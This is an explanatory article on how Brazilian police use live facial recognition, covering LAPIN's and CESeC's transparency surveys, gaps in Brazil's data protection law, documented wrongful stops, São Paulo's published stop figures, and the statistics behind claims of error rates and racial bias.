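# Cynthia Picolo and LAPIN on facial recognition in Brazilian public security

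## Who Cynthia Picolo and LAPIN are, and how Brazilian police use facial recognition

Cynthia Picolo is a Brazilian lawyer and researcher who works on the regulation of artificial intelligence and surveillance technology. She has directed the Laboratory of Public Policy and Internet (LAPIN), a non-profit research and advocacy organisation in Brasília. She and Pablo Nunes wrote LAPIN's 2024 report on how little Brazilian authorities disclose about facial recognition. Facial recognition software turns an image of a face into numbers and compares them with those of stored faces. Brazilian police use it mainly to look for people with open arrest warrants in streets, stations, stadiums and festival crowds. Brazil's data protection law leaves most of this use to a separate law that Congress was supposed to write.

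### LAPIN and Picolo

Bruna Santos, an early coordinator of LAPIN, was taking a master's degree in internet regulation at the University of Brasília while she held the post, according to the Internet Society's profile *Bruna Santos*. One of LAPIN's founders dates their role as co-founder and councillor to 2020 in *Laboratorio de Políticas Públicas e Internet*, an entry on the research portal of VUB, a university in Brussels.

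LAPIN describes itself most fully in its *Carta de interesse em participar das eleições do CGI.br*, an August 2023 letter asking the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee for a vote in its elections. In the letter, LAPIN calls itself an independent centre for research and action. It studies the social, economic, ethical and legal effects of digital technology, teaches the public about them, proposes policy, and works with governments, legislators and courts. It also belongs to the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of Brazilian digital rights groups, so some positions it supports are the coalition's rather than its own. The Datasphere Initiative's directory profile, *Laboratory for Public Policy and the Internet*, lists researchers, lawyers and engineers among LAPIN's contributors. It gives LAPIN's project areas as data protection and the digital economy, which includes matters like open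 banking.

Picolo, who signed the 2023 letter as executive director, came to the subject from company law. Her CV shows a few months in 2011 as a legal assistant in a Campinas office that handles alternatives to prison, then two years as a lawyer in the international department of Indústrias Romi, a machine-tool maker, where she negotiated technology transfer contracts and managed intellectual property. It lists courses in data protection from 2020. From 2021 it lists her coordination of the AI working group of the coalition, which lobbies government bodies, as well as several official posts inside government. She co-coordinated the science ministry's group on public security for the Brazilian AI strategy and sat on the federal government's central data governance committee.

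### From the camera to the police stop

A phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it performs verification, which compares one face with one stored face. Identification compares one face with a whole database to find out whether the person is in it, as Fundação Heinrich Böll (2024) explains in a technical note. Live identification does this in real time for every face that passes a camera, using a watchlist, usually of people with open arrest warrants, as the database.

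The details vary by supplier, but the usual sequence is this:

1. A camera sends video to a server, and the software picks out still frames.
2. A detection program finds the faces in each frame. It drops those that are too small, blurred or turned away, and straightens the rest.
3. A neural network converts each face into a template, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Its training pushes two photographs of the same person towards similar lists and photographs of different people towards dissimilar ones.
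4. The software compares the new template with every template on the watchlist and computes a similarity score for each pair. A common measure treats the two lists as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way.
5. If the best score reaches a preset threshold, the system sends an alert with the two images. Below the threshold nothing happens.
6. An operator, where there is one, looks at the images and decides whether to send a patrol.
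7. Officers stop the person, ask for documents and check whether the warrant is really theirs.

Everything after step 4 depends on the threshold. A false positive is an alert that names the wrong person. Raising the threshold reduces false positives, so police stop fewer strangers, but the system misses more of the people on the list. Lowering it has the opposite effect. No setting removes both errors, because the scores overlap. A wanted man in a cap under a street lamp may score lower against his own photograph than a passer-by scores against a photograph of someone he resembles.

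A threshold that works well on a short watchlist can also perform badly on a national one, because each added entry is another chance for a false match. If a stranger's face has a probability *p* of reaching the threshold against any single entry, and the comparisons are independent (they are only roughly so), the probability of at least one false match against *N* entries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With an invented *p* of one in ten million and a list of 100,000 people, that is about one in a hundred for each stranger who walks past.

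Errors can come from the software itself as well as from the threshold. AlSur, a consortium of Latin American digital rights organisations, points out that faults in the software's design or training can also lead to false positives, especially when police use it to monitor public space.

The news outlet Brasil de Fato reported a case from Rio de Janeiro that shows what the last step can look like. Police at Bonsucesso station went straight to a man named Natan. After some time, they showed him the picture that had led them to stop him. It was of a man with a head wound and had apparently been taken inside a police station. Natan said it was not him, and after a tense exchange the officers agreed. When he asked why they had picked him out, they pointed to a camera across the station. The human check worked in that he was not arrested, but it came after the stop.

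### How far the cameras have spread

Brazil divides policing among several forces. State military police patrol the streets, state civil police investigate crimes, and many cities have a municipal guard. Each force can acquire its own facial recognition system. Brasil de Fato found that the police forces in Rio have used different technologies and that a consortium of municipalities has another. This is one reason no single register shows how the technology is used nationwide.

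Brasil de Fato reports that facial recognition has been used in Brazil since 2011. Public bodies began adopting it more widely with the 2014 football World Cup and the 2016 Olympics, according to a study by the Federal Public Defender's Office (DPU) and CESeC, a public security research centre in Rio, reported in O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025). A 2019 survey found the technology in only 37 cities, according to the headline of Informe Manaus' *Tecnologias de reconhecimento facial são usadas em 37 cidades no país*. One of the researchers, Marie Hurel, complained at the time that its promoters presented it as a silver bullet for public security.

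The federal government promoted facial recognition that year. In January 2019, legislators from new president Jair Bolsonaro's party travelled to China to look at its camera surveillance. In October, the Ministry of Justice issued Portaria 793, an order allowing the National Public Security Fund to pay for video monitoring with facial recognition. States could now bid for federal money to buy systems they might not have bought from their own budgets. CESeC/DPU's *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica* (2025), a set of slides on the study, credits the order with consolidating the technology's use.

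Pablo Nunes, who coordinates CESeC, objects to where money for facial recognition has gone. In *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*, his slides for the Chamber of Deputies, he notes that between 20% and 50% of public school pupils had no internet access in the Goiás cities that received it. Some towns in Bahia got the technology while fewer than 5% of households had sanitation. A mayor could answer that a grant earmarked for cameras can't be spent on sewers.

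The best-known figures come from O Panóptico, a CESeC project that has counted facial recognition schemes since 2019. Rápido no Ar's *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil* reported an earlier count of 195 projects, with at least one in every state, and 509 arrests between 2019 and 2022, a number that Nunes considered far too low. In December 2023, Brasil de Fato (2023) put the total at about 200 projects. By April 2025 there were 376 active projects, with almost 83 million people potentially under watch, about 40% of the population, and at least R$160 million in public spending. CESeC/DPU's slides give 337 projects and 81 million people, probably from an earlier version of the database. By September 2025 the count had reached 442 projects and 87 million people.

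Projeto Panóptico's *Metodologia de monitoramento* explains what these numbers include. An "active" project may be in regular use, in occasional use at festivals, in testing, or still out to tender, so some of the 376 had not yet scanned anyone. The count includes schools and stadiums but not shops and banks. The team gathers its material from news sites, official gazettes, transparency portals, social media and information requests, and it now takes tips from the public through a form. Part of the rise since 2023 may therefore come from better searching, but that alone is unlikely to explain why the count more than doubled in under two years.

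O Panóptico calculates its figure of 87 million people "potentially watched" by adding up the 2022 census populations of all municipalities where a project in public places is in use or in testing, counting each municipality once. The figure therefore includes residents who never pass a camera and leaves out tourists who do, so it does not show how many people have been scanned. São Paulo, with about 11.5 million inhabitants, accounts for more than an eighth of the total. The method also helps to explain why the number of projects grew by about 18% between April and September 2025 while the population figure grew by only 5%, since a second project in a city that already has one adds no people, and neither does a project still out to tender.

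Project counts also do not measure size. São Paulo's municipal network, Smart Sampa, covers up to 75,000 cameras, according to The Rio Times' *São Paulo Guard Probed Over Camera Leak* (2026). The article reports a police inquiry into a city guard suspected of leaking logins to the network. Nunes had warned of leaks. He puts the network's cost at R$10 million a month and cites a study that found no significant change in São Paulo's crime figures from its facial recognition cameras. The study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a place that received a policy with the change over the same period in places that did not. The result is evidence against the claim that the cameras deter crime, but it does not settle whether they help find fugitives, which police also want them to do.

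Political demand for facial recognition has not fallen. Rio's military police plan to run 77 facial recognition cameras in Copacabana for New Year's Eve 2026, according to DOL's *Réveillon em Copacabana terá 77 câmeras de reconhecimento facial* (2026). Before the 2026 state elections, Freitas (2026) found in *Câmeras, IA e repressão unem candidatos dos estados com polícias mais letais* that candidates for governor from the left, the right and the far right all proposed more AI and live video, and paid little attention to killings by police.

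Ferreira (2025) collected 278 questionnaire responses from civil and military police in the Federal District and also interviewed officers. Most thought facial recognition was effective for locating suspects and shortening searches, but officers still rarely used it at work. The main obstacles they named included unclear rules and a lack of legal backing.

### What the data protection law leaves out

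Brazil's 2018 general data protection law, the LGPD, treats biometric data as sensitive and sets conditions for anyone who handles it. Article 4, item III, exempts processing done exclusively for public security, national defence, state security or the investigation and prosecution of crimes. The legislature chose this exemption deliberately, as a commission of jurists explained when it presented a draft law on police data (Câmara dos Deputados, 2020). The same article calls for a specific law to cover such processing. Five years after the jurists' draft, Ferreira still called a national framework urgent.

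Despite the exclusion, paragraph 1 of the article requires the future law to allow only proportionate and strictly necessary measures, and to respect due process, the LGPD's general principles and the rights of the people whose data the police hold. It is open to argument whether those principles already bind police. On a narrow reading, they bind only Congress, which leaves police almost unrestricted until it passes the law. On a broader reading, they are a minimum that applies now, since it would be odd if Congress could loosen the rules by failing to legislate.

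The remaining, more concrete paragraphs let private companies process this kind of data only under the supervision of a public body. Paragraph 4 forbids any private company from processing the whole of such a database unless the state owns all the company's capital. These limits matter where a supplier runs the system. Under paragraph 3, in the wording of *Lei n° 13.709 Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados* (2018), the national data protection authority, the ANPD, issues technical opinions or recommendations on the excluded activities. It must also request impact reports from those responsible, which set out the risks of a body's use of personal data and the measures taken against them. The recommendations are not binding, and the paragraph does not oblige a police force to publish the report.

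The ANPD has used the powers it has. One case involved Estádio Seguro, a Ministry of Justice project that checked, among other things, whether people buying football tickets had open arrest warrants. There, the ANPD (2025) cited its earlier conclusion that paragraphs 1 and 3 reserve powers for it in this field.

Police can also write impact reports. Polícia Federal's *Relatório de Impacto à Proteção de Dados Pessoais* covers facial biometrics used to detect identity fraud, and it cites Article 4, item III, as the legal basis for the processing. This is a strange use of the provision, which exempts an activity from the LGPD but does not authorise it. Any authority to process the data has to come from elsewhere, and the report also cites the Constitution and the Code of Criminal Procedure.

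The ANPD can do far more outside public security. In August 2026 it ordered schools in Paraná state to stop taking attendance by facial recognition immediately, and gave the state ten days to confirm that they had. The pilot covered about a million pupils in 2,136 institutions, according to SC Media's *Brazil’s data authority orders halt to facial recognition in Paraná schools* (2026). The ANPD found that the state had not shown an adequate legal basis, and that the system was disproportionate because there were less invasive ways of taking attendance. Even in this case the process was slow, having begun in December 2024, according to a technical note by ANPD (2026).

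Much therefore depends on the word "exclusively", which *Inaplicabilidade da Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados* (2023) also considers in its study of the exclusion. A camera used only to search for fugitives falls outside most of the law. A system used to admit ticket holders to a stadium and also check them for warrants has two purposes, and there is a good case that the full LGPD governs at least the first.

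Congress has several ways to close the gap. PL 2338/2023, the bill for a general law on artificial intelligence, contains a rule on live identification. A narrower bill, PL 1828/23, was on the Chamber's agenda in July 2026, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara pode votar projeto que regulamenta uso de câmeras de reconhecimento facial* (2026). The narrower bill would permit facial recognition cameras in streets, stations and public buildings but forbid mass surveillance. A search for a missing person would require a formal request and a time limit.

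Researchers can already request information from public bodies without waiting for either bill. The 2011 Access to Information Law (LAI) requires these bodies, including the police, to answer unless a ground for secrecy applies. O Panóptico draws part of its count from the replies.

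## What LAPIN's surveys of 2021 and 2024 found

LAPIN has used the same law to question authorities about facial recognition. It sent its first requests in late 2020, and most authorities replied but said little about how well their systems worked. In July 2021, LAPIN published a report on facial recognition and surveillance cameras in Brazil's public administration. In 2024, it worked with CESeC on a study that graded the transparency of 50 public security projects. Almost half of the projects gave no useful reply.

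### What LAPIN learned in 2021

Carolina Reis and colleagues wrote the July 2021 report. *O paradoxo da proteção* (Duarte and Oliveira, 2025) cites it for two criticisms: officials had so much discretion over these technologies that their decisions could be arbitrary, and no mechanism guaranteed the rights of the people whose data they held. There was also no systematic public information about how authorities used the systems, what data they collected or what results they got.

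A study from the following month describes the requests in more detail. In *Tecnologia de vigilância na América Latina*, Pisanu, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) investigated the companies that supply surveillance equipment to Argentina, Brazil and Ecuador. Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, published the study, and LAPIN wrote its chapter on Brazil. Six people from LAPIN are among the authors, but Picolo is not.

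LAPIN sent 33 requests to bodies such as state security departments, police forces, city halls and public transport services. At the federal level, it questioned the tax authority and SERPRO, a state-owned company that processes government data. Five bodies had not answered when the study closed: the security department of Ceará, a state department in Piauí, and the city halls of Anápolis, Pilar and Arapiraca. If each request went to a different body, about 85% replied. Most replies were generic, and LAPIN appealed in some cases.

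LAPIN found several uses of facial recognition besides policing, which was the most prominent. In Alagoas, 102 municipalities used it to check the identity of people receiving social benefits, such as pregnant women and the families of malnourished children. Schools used it to take attendance and manage meals. São Paulo's buses used it to check that people travelling on free passes were the real holders, but the cameras recorded everyone who boarded. The network carried more than 1.5 million people a day.

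Suppliers were hard to trace. PRODATA, which provides the technology on about 2,000 buses in Brasília, says it develops its product entirely in-house, but a company representative told LAPIN in an interview that several components came from the United States and Israel. Pisanu and colleagues had particular trouble finding out how authorities used systems bought from local resellers instead of manufacturers.

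LAPIN found no authority that had bought its system through an ordinary open tender. It was most worried by equipment that companies had "donated" to local governments, which then tested it on the public. A tender makes the authority write down what it needs, what it will pay and why it chose a particular company, while a donation may leave no such record. Still, a mayor with little money might reasonably want to test a system before paying for one.

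Authorities rarely gave technical details. They mostly cited trade secrets and intellectual property, or said they didn't know. SERPRO refused to name its equipment suppliers or state its system's accuracy, even after LAPIN had used up every administrative appeal. LAPIN was considering taking the case to court when the study ended.

The few answers about accuracy were not very useful. Bahia's security department said that its system alerts police when the identification of a suspect reaches a 90% probability, but this threshold doesn't measure how many alerts are correct. The city of Campina Grande claimed an accuracy above 85% without explaining what the percentage measured, and added that its camera could zoom to two kilometres. Neither authority said how many false positives its system produced, how many wanted people it missed, or how it performed in different light or on different skin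 colours.

Another research group reported a similar lack of information in an article for the legal news site Migalhas (2021). It checked the websites of several city halls and their transport departments and found no indication of whether impact reports existed. The LGPD's exemption for public security probably doesn't explain this, because checking bus passes is not police work.

### How the 2024 study scored 50 projects

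Scholars credit the 2024 study, *Vigilância por lentes opacas* ("Surveillance through opaque lenses"), to different people. Duarte and Oliveira list T. Lima as its author and CESeC as its publisher. Souza, Ribeiro and Banchik, in *A controvérsia da utilização de Tecnologias de Reconhecimento Facial no Brasil*, credit Picolo and Nunes with a 2024 survey estimating that about 37% of Brazilians were under some kind of facial surveillance. So it is safer to attribute the study's findings to LAPIN and CESeC than to Picolo personally.

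The researchers scored 50 of the projects that O Panóptico follows, from all five regions of Brazil, on two kinds of transparency. Active transparency means that a public body publishes information without being asked, such as costs, results and how it handles the images. Passive transparency means that it provides information in response to a request under the Access to Information Law. For both, the researchers considered whether information was available, clear, complete and useful, and they then combined the two scores into one index.

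São Paulo's municipal project was the only one of the 50 to earn the maximum seven points for active transparency. Seventeen projects (34%) scored zero because the researchers found no published information about them, and another 56% scored between three and five. On passive transparency, 22 projects scored zero because the authority either ignored the request for information or gave no substantive answer. On the combined index, more than 70% of projects scored below four, and about 18% scored zero.

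Duarte and Oliveira quote these results without the formula for the index, but the numbers reveal something about it. Far more projects scored zero on one half than scored zero overall, so the researchers can't have multiplied the two scores. They probably added or averaged them, in which case a project could only score zero overall by scoring zero on both. About nine projects did. The rest of the split follows by subtraction:

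| | Gave a useful reply | Gave no useful reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published something | 20 | 13 | 33 |
| Published nothing | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Total | 28 | 22 | 50 |

On this reconstruction, only 20 of the 50 projects both published something and gave a useful reply to a request. Publishing was a weak guide to whether a project would reply usefully. About 61% of the projects that published something gave a useful reply, compared with 47% of those that published nothing, and with groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance.

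São Paulo's project earned full marks for the quantity and quality of what it published, yet the researchers found no clear information on how it used facial recognition in operations. A high score on the index therefore means that an authority publishes a lot compared with the others, but outsiders may still be unable to follow what happens between an alert and an arrest.

### What the authorities left out

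More than 70% of the projects gave no information on how the authority had acquired the system, according to Biometric Update's *Brazilian groups call for ban on facial recognition*. This fits LAPIN's finding three years earlier, when it could not identify any open tender. The missing information does not show that the purchases were improper, since a city may have held a proper tender but failed to put the documents where people could find them.

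LAPIN found no impact report for about 80% of the projects. The missing reports may never have been written, or they may have been kept private. The difference matters because an authority that has written down the risks has at least thought about them. The LGPD does not oblige police to publish these reports.

Nor did 80% of agencies give the number of people arrested with the help of facial recognition. This is a more surprising omission, because arrests are the main thing that police cite in the technology's favour. Bahia was the great exception. It reported 1,750 arrests over six years, more than any other state that supplied figures. More than half were for minor matters, such as theft and unpaid child support. (Unpaid child support is a civil matter in Brazil, but a judge can jail a debtor for it, so debtors can end up with warrants.)

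Pisanu and colleagues counted more than 200 arrests in Bahia between December 2018 and August 2020, or about 10 a month. If their total and the later one count the same thing, the rate over the next four years was about 30 a month. More cameras, better software, a longer watchlist or a lower threshold could each have caused that rise, and the cause can't be determined from the arrest totals alone.

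The mix of offences can also be read in two ways. Critics can fairly say that the state justified the cameras by pointing to violent crime and then used them largely on petty thieves and debtors. The police can answer that a court issued each warrant and that officers should not choose which ones to enforce. Judging between these readings would require knowing the mix of offences on the watchlist. If most open warrants in Bahia are for minor matters, a system that found wanted people at random would produce much the same result.

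LAPIN's researchers obtained almost no data on errors. Most agencies gave no figures for false positives, and some said the figures were confidential when the researchers pressed. In its 2024 study, LAPIN called the lack of data "a worrying scenario" and said it was unclear whether the figures existed.

### What can be concluded from silence

Without figures on errors, nobody outside the police can tell whether a system works well. If officers in Bahia stopped 2,000 people to make their 1,750 arrests, 250 stops did not lead to an arrest. If they stopped 20,000, that number rises to 18,250. Bahia's arrest total is compatible with both cases, and it may include people whom officers arrested by mistake.

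The lack of published error figures does not show that the systems work badly. Most agencies also withheld arrest numbers, which would usually help their case, and acquisition details, which would often be harmless. This looks more like a general habit of not publishing, or of not keeping records, than like concealment of bad results. If agencies had disclosed everything except their errors, it would be more persuasive to infer that the error figures were probably bad, since a force with good ones would have every reason to publish them.

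Rio de Janeiro is a partial exception. Brasil de Fato found that the military police battalion in the case of Natan, the man stopped at Bonsucesso station, had posted on social media in 2024 about three other uses of facial recognition, all presented as successes. There was no comparable information about failures. When a police force publicizes only its successes, the public has reason to suspect that it has more failures than it would like to admit.

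In the force's reply about Natan, its press office said that control centre staff had found no record of an alert from the system in the Bonsucesso area that day. There may have been no alert, in which case the officers were wrong or untruthful when they pointed to the camera, or there may have been one that nobody logged. If mistaken alerts can go unrecorded, a force could answer a request for its false positives honestly and still give a number that is far too low. A useful disclosure rule would therefore have to cover what police must record as well as what they must release.

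Souza and colleagues report that the security forces defend the technology as an aid to investigations that saves public money, and treat errors as isolated cases. They may be right, but judging whether errors are isolated requires knowing the number of alerts or stops, which most agencies have not released. Police can't reasonably ask the public to accept their claim about error rates while they classify the errors as confidential.

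Publishing annual totals, such as the number of people whom police stopped by mistake last year, would not help a fugitive avoid cameras or reveal how a supplier built its software. There are sound reasons to keep some other details secret. A fugitive could use a list of camera positions, and perhaps even the alert threshold, to avoid detection, and trade secrecy may protect a supplier's code.

The 50 projects surveyed may also not represent the rest. They were a modest share of those in Brazil even in 2024, and Nunes counted 442 the following year. If the researchers had drawn the 50 at random, a result of 80% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so a large majority of all projects would still lack impact reports. Without a random draw, the percentages strictly describe only the 50 projects.

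Any bias in the sample could run in either direction. O Panóptico finds many of its projects through public sources, so it tends to miss those that leave no trace, which would make the sample more open than the country as a whole. But the index counts every project equally, whatever its size, so São Paulo, with full marks for active transparency, counts the same as a small town that published nothing. The average Brazilian under the cameras may therefore live with a somewhat more open project than the average one in the sample. Still, the results are so lopsided that only a very unusual sample would reverse them.

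### Whether disclosure has improved

The survey by CESeC and the Federal Public Defender's Office (DPU), published in 2025, is the closest thing to a follow-up. The researchers contacted all 27 states (counting the Federal District) between July and December 2024, and 23 answered, according to O Jacaré. Amazonas, Maranhão, Paraíba and Sergipe did not. The 85% response rate looks like a clear improvement on the 2024 study, in which only 56% of projects gave a useful reply.

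The comparison with the 2025 survey is weak because a state can count as having answered without giving any useful information, and LAPIN's requests in 2020 also drew replies from about 85% of bodies. State governments usually have more staff to handle requests than the small cities that run many of the projects, and a public defender's office may get more attention than a non-profit group. The 2024 study was out by October of that year, so the 2025 survey covers much the same period and can't show whether the study changed anything.

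The answers produced the estimate of at least R$160 million in public spending. But Souza and colleagues cite a 2023 press report that the government of Bahia alone had invested about R$700 million in facial recognition. Bahia was not among the four states that failed to answer, so a missing response can't explain the gap. The larger figure may include ordinary cameras, networks and control rooms, or the state may have reported only part of its spending to the survey. Either way, the public still has no reliable figure for what the technology has cost, though this ought to be among the easiest things for a government to disclose.

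The 2025 survey also reached much the same conclusion as the earlier research. It found that the systems lacked transparency, outside oversight and common technical standards, and that this made serious errors, discrimination and wasted money more likely. Without common standards, states' error figures might not be comparable even if police forces published them, because one state could count every alert and another only the alerts that lead to a stop.

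Some police data have since come out in *Reconhecimento Facial* (2026), a study from a training course for military police officers in Rio de Janeiro. It uses statistics supplied by the force to examine how effective the technology is in arresting fugitives. At least one large force therefore holds figures that researchers can analyse. An officer who studies the force as part of a promotion course is not an independent auditor, so it would be more reassuring if the force gave outsiders the figures on the same terms.

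A 2025 order from the Ministry of Justice set new federal rules. In *Portaria MJSP nº961/2025 e o reconhecimento facial no Brasil*, Lannes and Furuya set out to check whether state and municipal projects comply with it. Six years after the federal government began paying for facial recognition systems, they still had to get their data from reports by O Panóptico, a project of CESeC, a research centre in Rio. CESeC also uses O Panóptico's database to publish estimates of how much each state has spent.

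## Mistaken identifications, error rates and racial bias

Most agencies gave LAPIN no figures for false positives, so the public mainly learns of errors from victims and journalists. CESeC found 24 facial recognition failures between 2019 and April 2025, according to O Jacaré, but nobody knows the total number of alerts or stops needed to calculate an error rate. São Paulo has since published its own counts, which show more wrongful detentions from outdated warrants than from misidentifications. Laboratory tests give good reason to suspect racial bias in the software, but the two Brazilian percentages that critics quote most often don't measure it.

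### Four mistaken stops

In 2022, police at a June festival in Bahia arrested a security guard, a Black man, in front of his wife and son. He spent 26 days in jail on a warrant for a 2012 robbery. Souza and colleagues trace the mistake to that year, when police caught the real robber in the act and he gave them the guard's name. The state public defender's office found that nobody had checked the robber's identity against a photo ID. The robber left custody in 2013 despite a sentence of five years and four months, and a court later issued a warrant in the guard's name.

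Bahia's security department said the software had found a 95% similarity. The database image was of the guard himself, so the software had matched him correctly. The police record was wrong, and a more accurate algorithm would have led to the same arrest.

The department never explained why it had a photograph of a man with no criminal history. Someone may have looked up the name on the warrant and attached the picture that came with it, but this is a guess. Fundação Heinrich Böll (2023) complains in a guide to facial recognition that, without a specific law, it is unclear how public bodies store and share facial data.

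In November 2023, the software mistook Gildeane Taislane Santos, a young Black woman, for a wanted woman while she was out with friends at Pré-Caju, a music festival in Aracaju, the capital of Sergipe. Military police surrounded her. In *Surveillance Algorithms*, an article on facial recognition in Brazil, she says that officers took her phone, smashed her glass on the floor and put her in a police car. She had left her identity card at home, and the police accepted their mistake only when her parents brought it to the station. Better matching would have prevented the stop, but the alert did not require officers to treat her this way. Data Privacy Brasil reports that the force promised to review its protocols after a misidentification, apparently this one.

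Five months later the same force made a similar mistake in the same city. João Antônio Trindade Bastos, a 23-year-old personal trainer, was watching the final of the state football championship when officers took him from the stands to a room and searched him roughly. They checked all his documents and questioned him before telling him that the system had identified him as a fugitive, O Jacaré reports. He probably had his documents with him, in which case the officers could have asked for them at his seat. Bastos, who is Black, complained on social media, and the state government suspended the military police's use of the system. By then it had reportedly helped police detain more than ten people.

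In São Paulo, police held an 80-year-old man for ten hours in April 2025 after an alert from Smart Sampa, the city's camera network. Malay Mail (2026) reports that an 80-year-old retiree spent hours under arrest because the system had confused him with a rapist, but it dates the case to December. Either one of the dates is wrong or there were two cases. The first error was again a false match. An operator was then supposed to compare the images before sending a patrol, and the police station can use fingerprints to settle doubts, so several hours is a long time to establish that police had the wrong man.

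### What São Paulo's figures show

São Paulo, which scored best for active transparency in LAPIN and CESeC's 2024 study, has since counted its stops in two six-month reports, Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Relatório de Transparência* and Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Segundo Relatório de Transparência*:

| | Nov 2024–May 2025 | May–Nov 2025 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People stopped | 1,246 | 1,334 | 2,580 |
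| Arrested | 1,153 | 1,198 | 2,351 |
| Freed on the spot | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| Freed at the station: outdated warrant | 53 | 88 | 141 |
| Freed at the station: faulty record | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Freed at the station: wrong face | 23 | 36 | 59 |

About 91% of stops ended in an arrest. Police took 59 people to a station because of a mistaken facial match, which is 2.3% of stops, or slightly more than one person a week. They took in another 141 because of outdated warrants, 71 of which were for unpaid child support. One likely reason is that a debtor can pay and stop being wanted before a court updates the national warrant database.

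Both reports state that facial recognition errors led to no arrests, but the city counts only people whom police formally jailed as "arrested", which leaves out the 59. Orlando Morando, the city's security secretary, drew the same distinction when he told AFP, in a report carried by Malay Mail, that "no one remained imprisoned by mistake". Armed police handcuffed one psychiatric patient during therapy at a mental health centre, and he spent hours at a police station before the authorities said that his warrant was no longer valid.

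The city's count may also miss some mistakes. Miguel (2026), in *Smart Sampa samba em seus erros*, retells the case of a man police arrested at a public clinic on a 2018 warrant. He was already serving his sentence under an open regime, which let him live outside prison, but nobody had cleared the warrant. A judge noticed the error at a hearing the next day. The city had posted a video of the arrest on YouTube, and colleagues saw it while he was applying for a job as a driver. Miguel counts him among the outdated warrants, but the city's figure covers people police released at the station, so someone a judge freed a day later could easily be counted as a successful arrest.

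State lawyers blamed the national database, which the National Council of Justice maintains, and said the officers had merely acted on the alert. This is a fair account of where the error began. Smart Sampa's operators must check that a warrant is active, but they check it in the same database, so they can't tell when it is out of date. The state court still held the state responsible and awarded the man R$5,000.

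Smart Sampa's facial identification improved for a while. In early February 2025 the city raised the similarity threshold for an alert from 90% to 92%. A chart in the first report appears to show 17 of the 23 mistaken facial identifications before the change and six in the three and a half months after it. There were 36 in the next six months. Under the operating procedure approved in May and attached to the first report, operators were still supposed to act on alerts from 90%.

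The city attributes the rise to more cameras and a watchlist that had grown from about 80,000 faces to 172,000. The number of cameras rose from 21,310 in November 2024 to 40,000 in September 2025. Both changes make false matches more likely because the software compares more passers-by with a longer list. If the number of faces scanned grew in line with the number of cameras, the software was making about four times as many comparisons. Wrong-face cases rose from under two a month to six. These numbers are small, but they suggest that expanding the system can cancel out the benefit of a stricter threshold.

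### Why most alerts can be wrong

None of São Paulo's percentages is a false positive rate, the share of people not on the watchlist who set off an alert. Calculating that rate would require the city to disclose how many people the cameras scanned and how many alerts the operators dismissed. The rate would need to be extremely low, because almost nobody who walks past a camera is wanted.

Suppose that 100,000 people pass the cameras and 10 of them are on the watchlist. The software detects 90% of wanted people and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. (All these numbers are invented.)

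- Of the 10 wanted people, 9 set off an alert.
- Of the other 99,990, 0.1% set off an alert, which is about 100 people.

The operators receive about 109 alerts, of which 92% are wrong, even though the software ignored 99.9% of the strangers. In general, if *w* is the share of passers-by who are wanted, *d* the share of wanted people whom the software detects and *f* the false positive rate, the share of alerts that are correct is *wd* / (*wd* + (1 − *w*)*f*). When *w* is tiny, even a small *f* can produce far more false alerts than correct ones. If 1,000 of the 100,000 people were wanted, the same software would produce 900 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so about 90% would be correct.

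This helps explain a British figure that critics of facial recognition often repeat. In 2018 the campaign group Big Brother Watch reported that 98% of the London police's matches were wrong. That figure is a share of alerts, not of all faces scanned. In the invented crowd, 98% would mean about 441 false alerts alongside the 9 correct ones, a false positive rate of only 0.44%. Police who say that such a system is right about more than 99% of passers-by and critics who say that 98% of its matches are wrong could therefore both be correct.

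"Accuracy" therefore means little until someone defines it. Daniel Edler Duarte, a researcher on violence and policing, told *Surveillance Algorithms* that a system with the 95% accuracy its supporters claim would still make thousands of errors. If 95% accuracy means a false positive rate of 5%, he is clearly right, since scanning a crowd of 100,000 people would produce about 5,000 false alerts, more than any police force could send patrols to check.

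Screening by human operators could explain how a system with mostly wrong alerts can lead to mostly correct stops. If operators dismissed 95 of the 100 false alerts in the example and kept all the correct ones, police would make 14 stops, nine of them justified. Something like this may happen in São Paulo, but no one can check this from the city's reports.

São Paulo's results are hard to reconcile with the study by CESeC and the Federal Public Defender's Office, which, according to O Jacaré, states that more than half of police stops prompted by facial recognition in Brazil were misidentifications. In São Paulo the share was at most 3%, even if everyone the guards freed on the spot had been misidentified. Other forces may screen their alerts less carefully, or the national claim may rest on a small or unusual set of stops. The city's count is weakened by coming from the government that runs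 the cameras, but it includes both the numerator and the denominator. That makes it the better guide to São Paulo, though not to Brazil as a whole.

### The 90% and 83% figures

Brazilian researchers usually count as Black anyone whom official records list as *preta* (black) or *parda* (brown). A monitoring network that includes CESeC reported that, by this definition, over 90% of the people arrested through facial recognition in 2019 were Black. Brasil de Fato puts the figure at 90.5% and treats it as a sign that the cameras' errors mainly affect Black people. But the figure is a share of all these arrests, most of which may have been of the right person.

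The percentage also covers only people whose race the researchers knew. There were 184 arrests that year, and people usually cite the percentage without saying how many had race recorded. It could be 19 people out of 21 or 152 out of 168, since both come to 90.5%. If 80% of the people on the watchlists were Black, chance alone would produce at least 19 out of 21 about 18% of the time, but at least 152 out of 168 less than once in a thousand.

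Black people made up about two-thirds of Brazil's prisoners in 2019, which was already disproportionate, so 90.5% of those arrested looks high even by comparison. But the national figure is a poor comparison if many of the arrests took place in Bahia, where about 80% of residents are Black. It would be fairer to compare the people arrested with those on the watchlists in the same states. Even if the gap remained, where the cameras were placed could explain it.

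Even a reliable figure for the Black share of arrests would be weak evidence about the algorithm, because software that is worse at recognising Black faces can lower that share. If 70 Black and 30 white fugitives on a watchlist all walk past a camera, software that detects 90% of each group leads police to arrest 63 Black people and 27 white people, so 70% of those arrested are Black. If the software detects only 70% of the Black fugitives but still 90% of the white ones, police arrest 49 Black people and 27 white people, and the Black share falls to about 64%.

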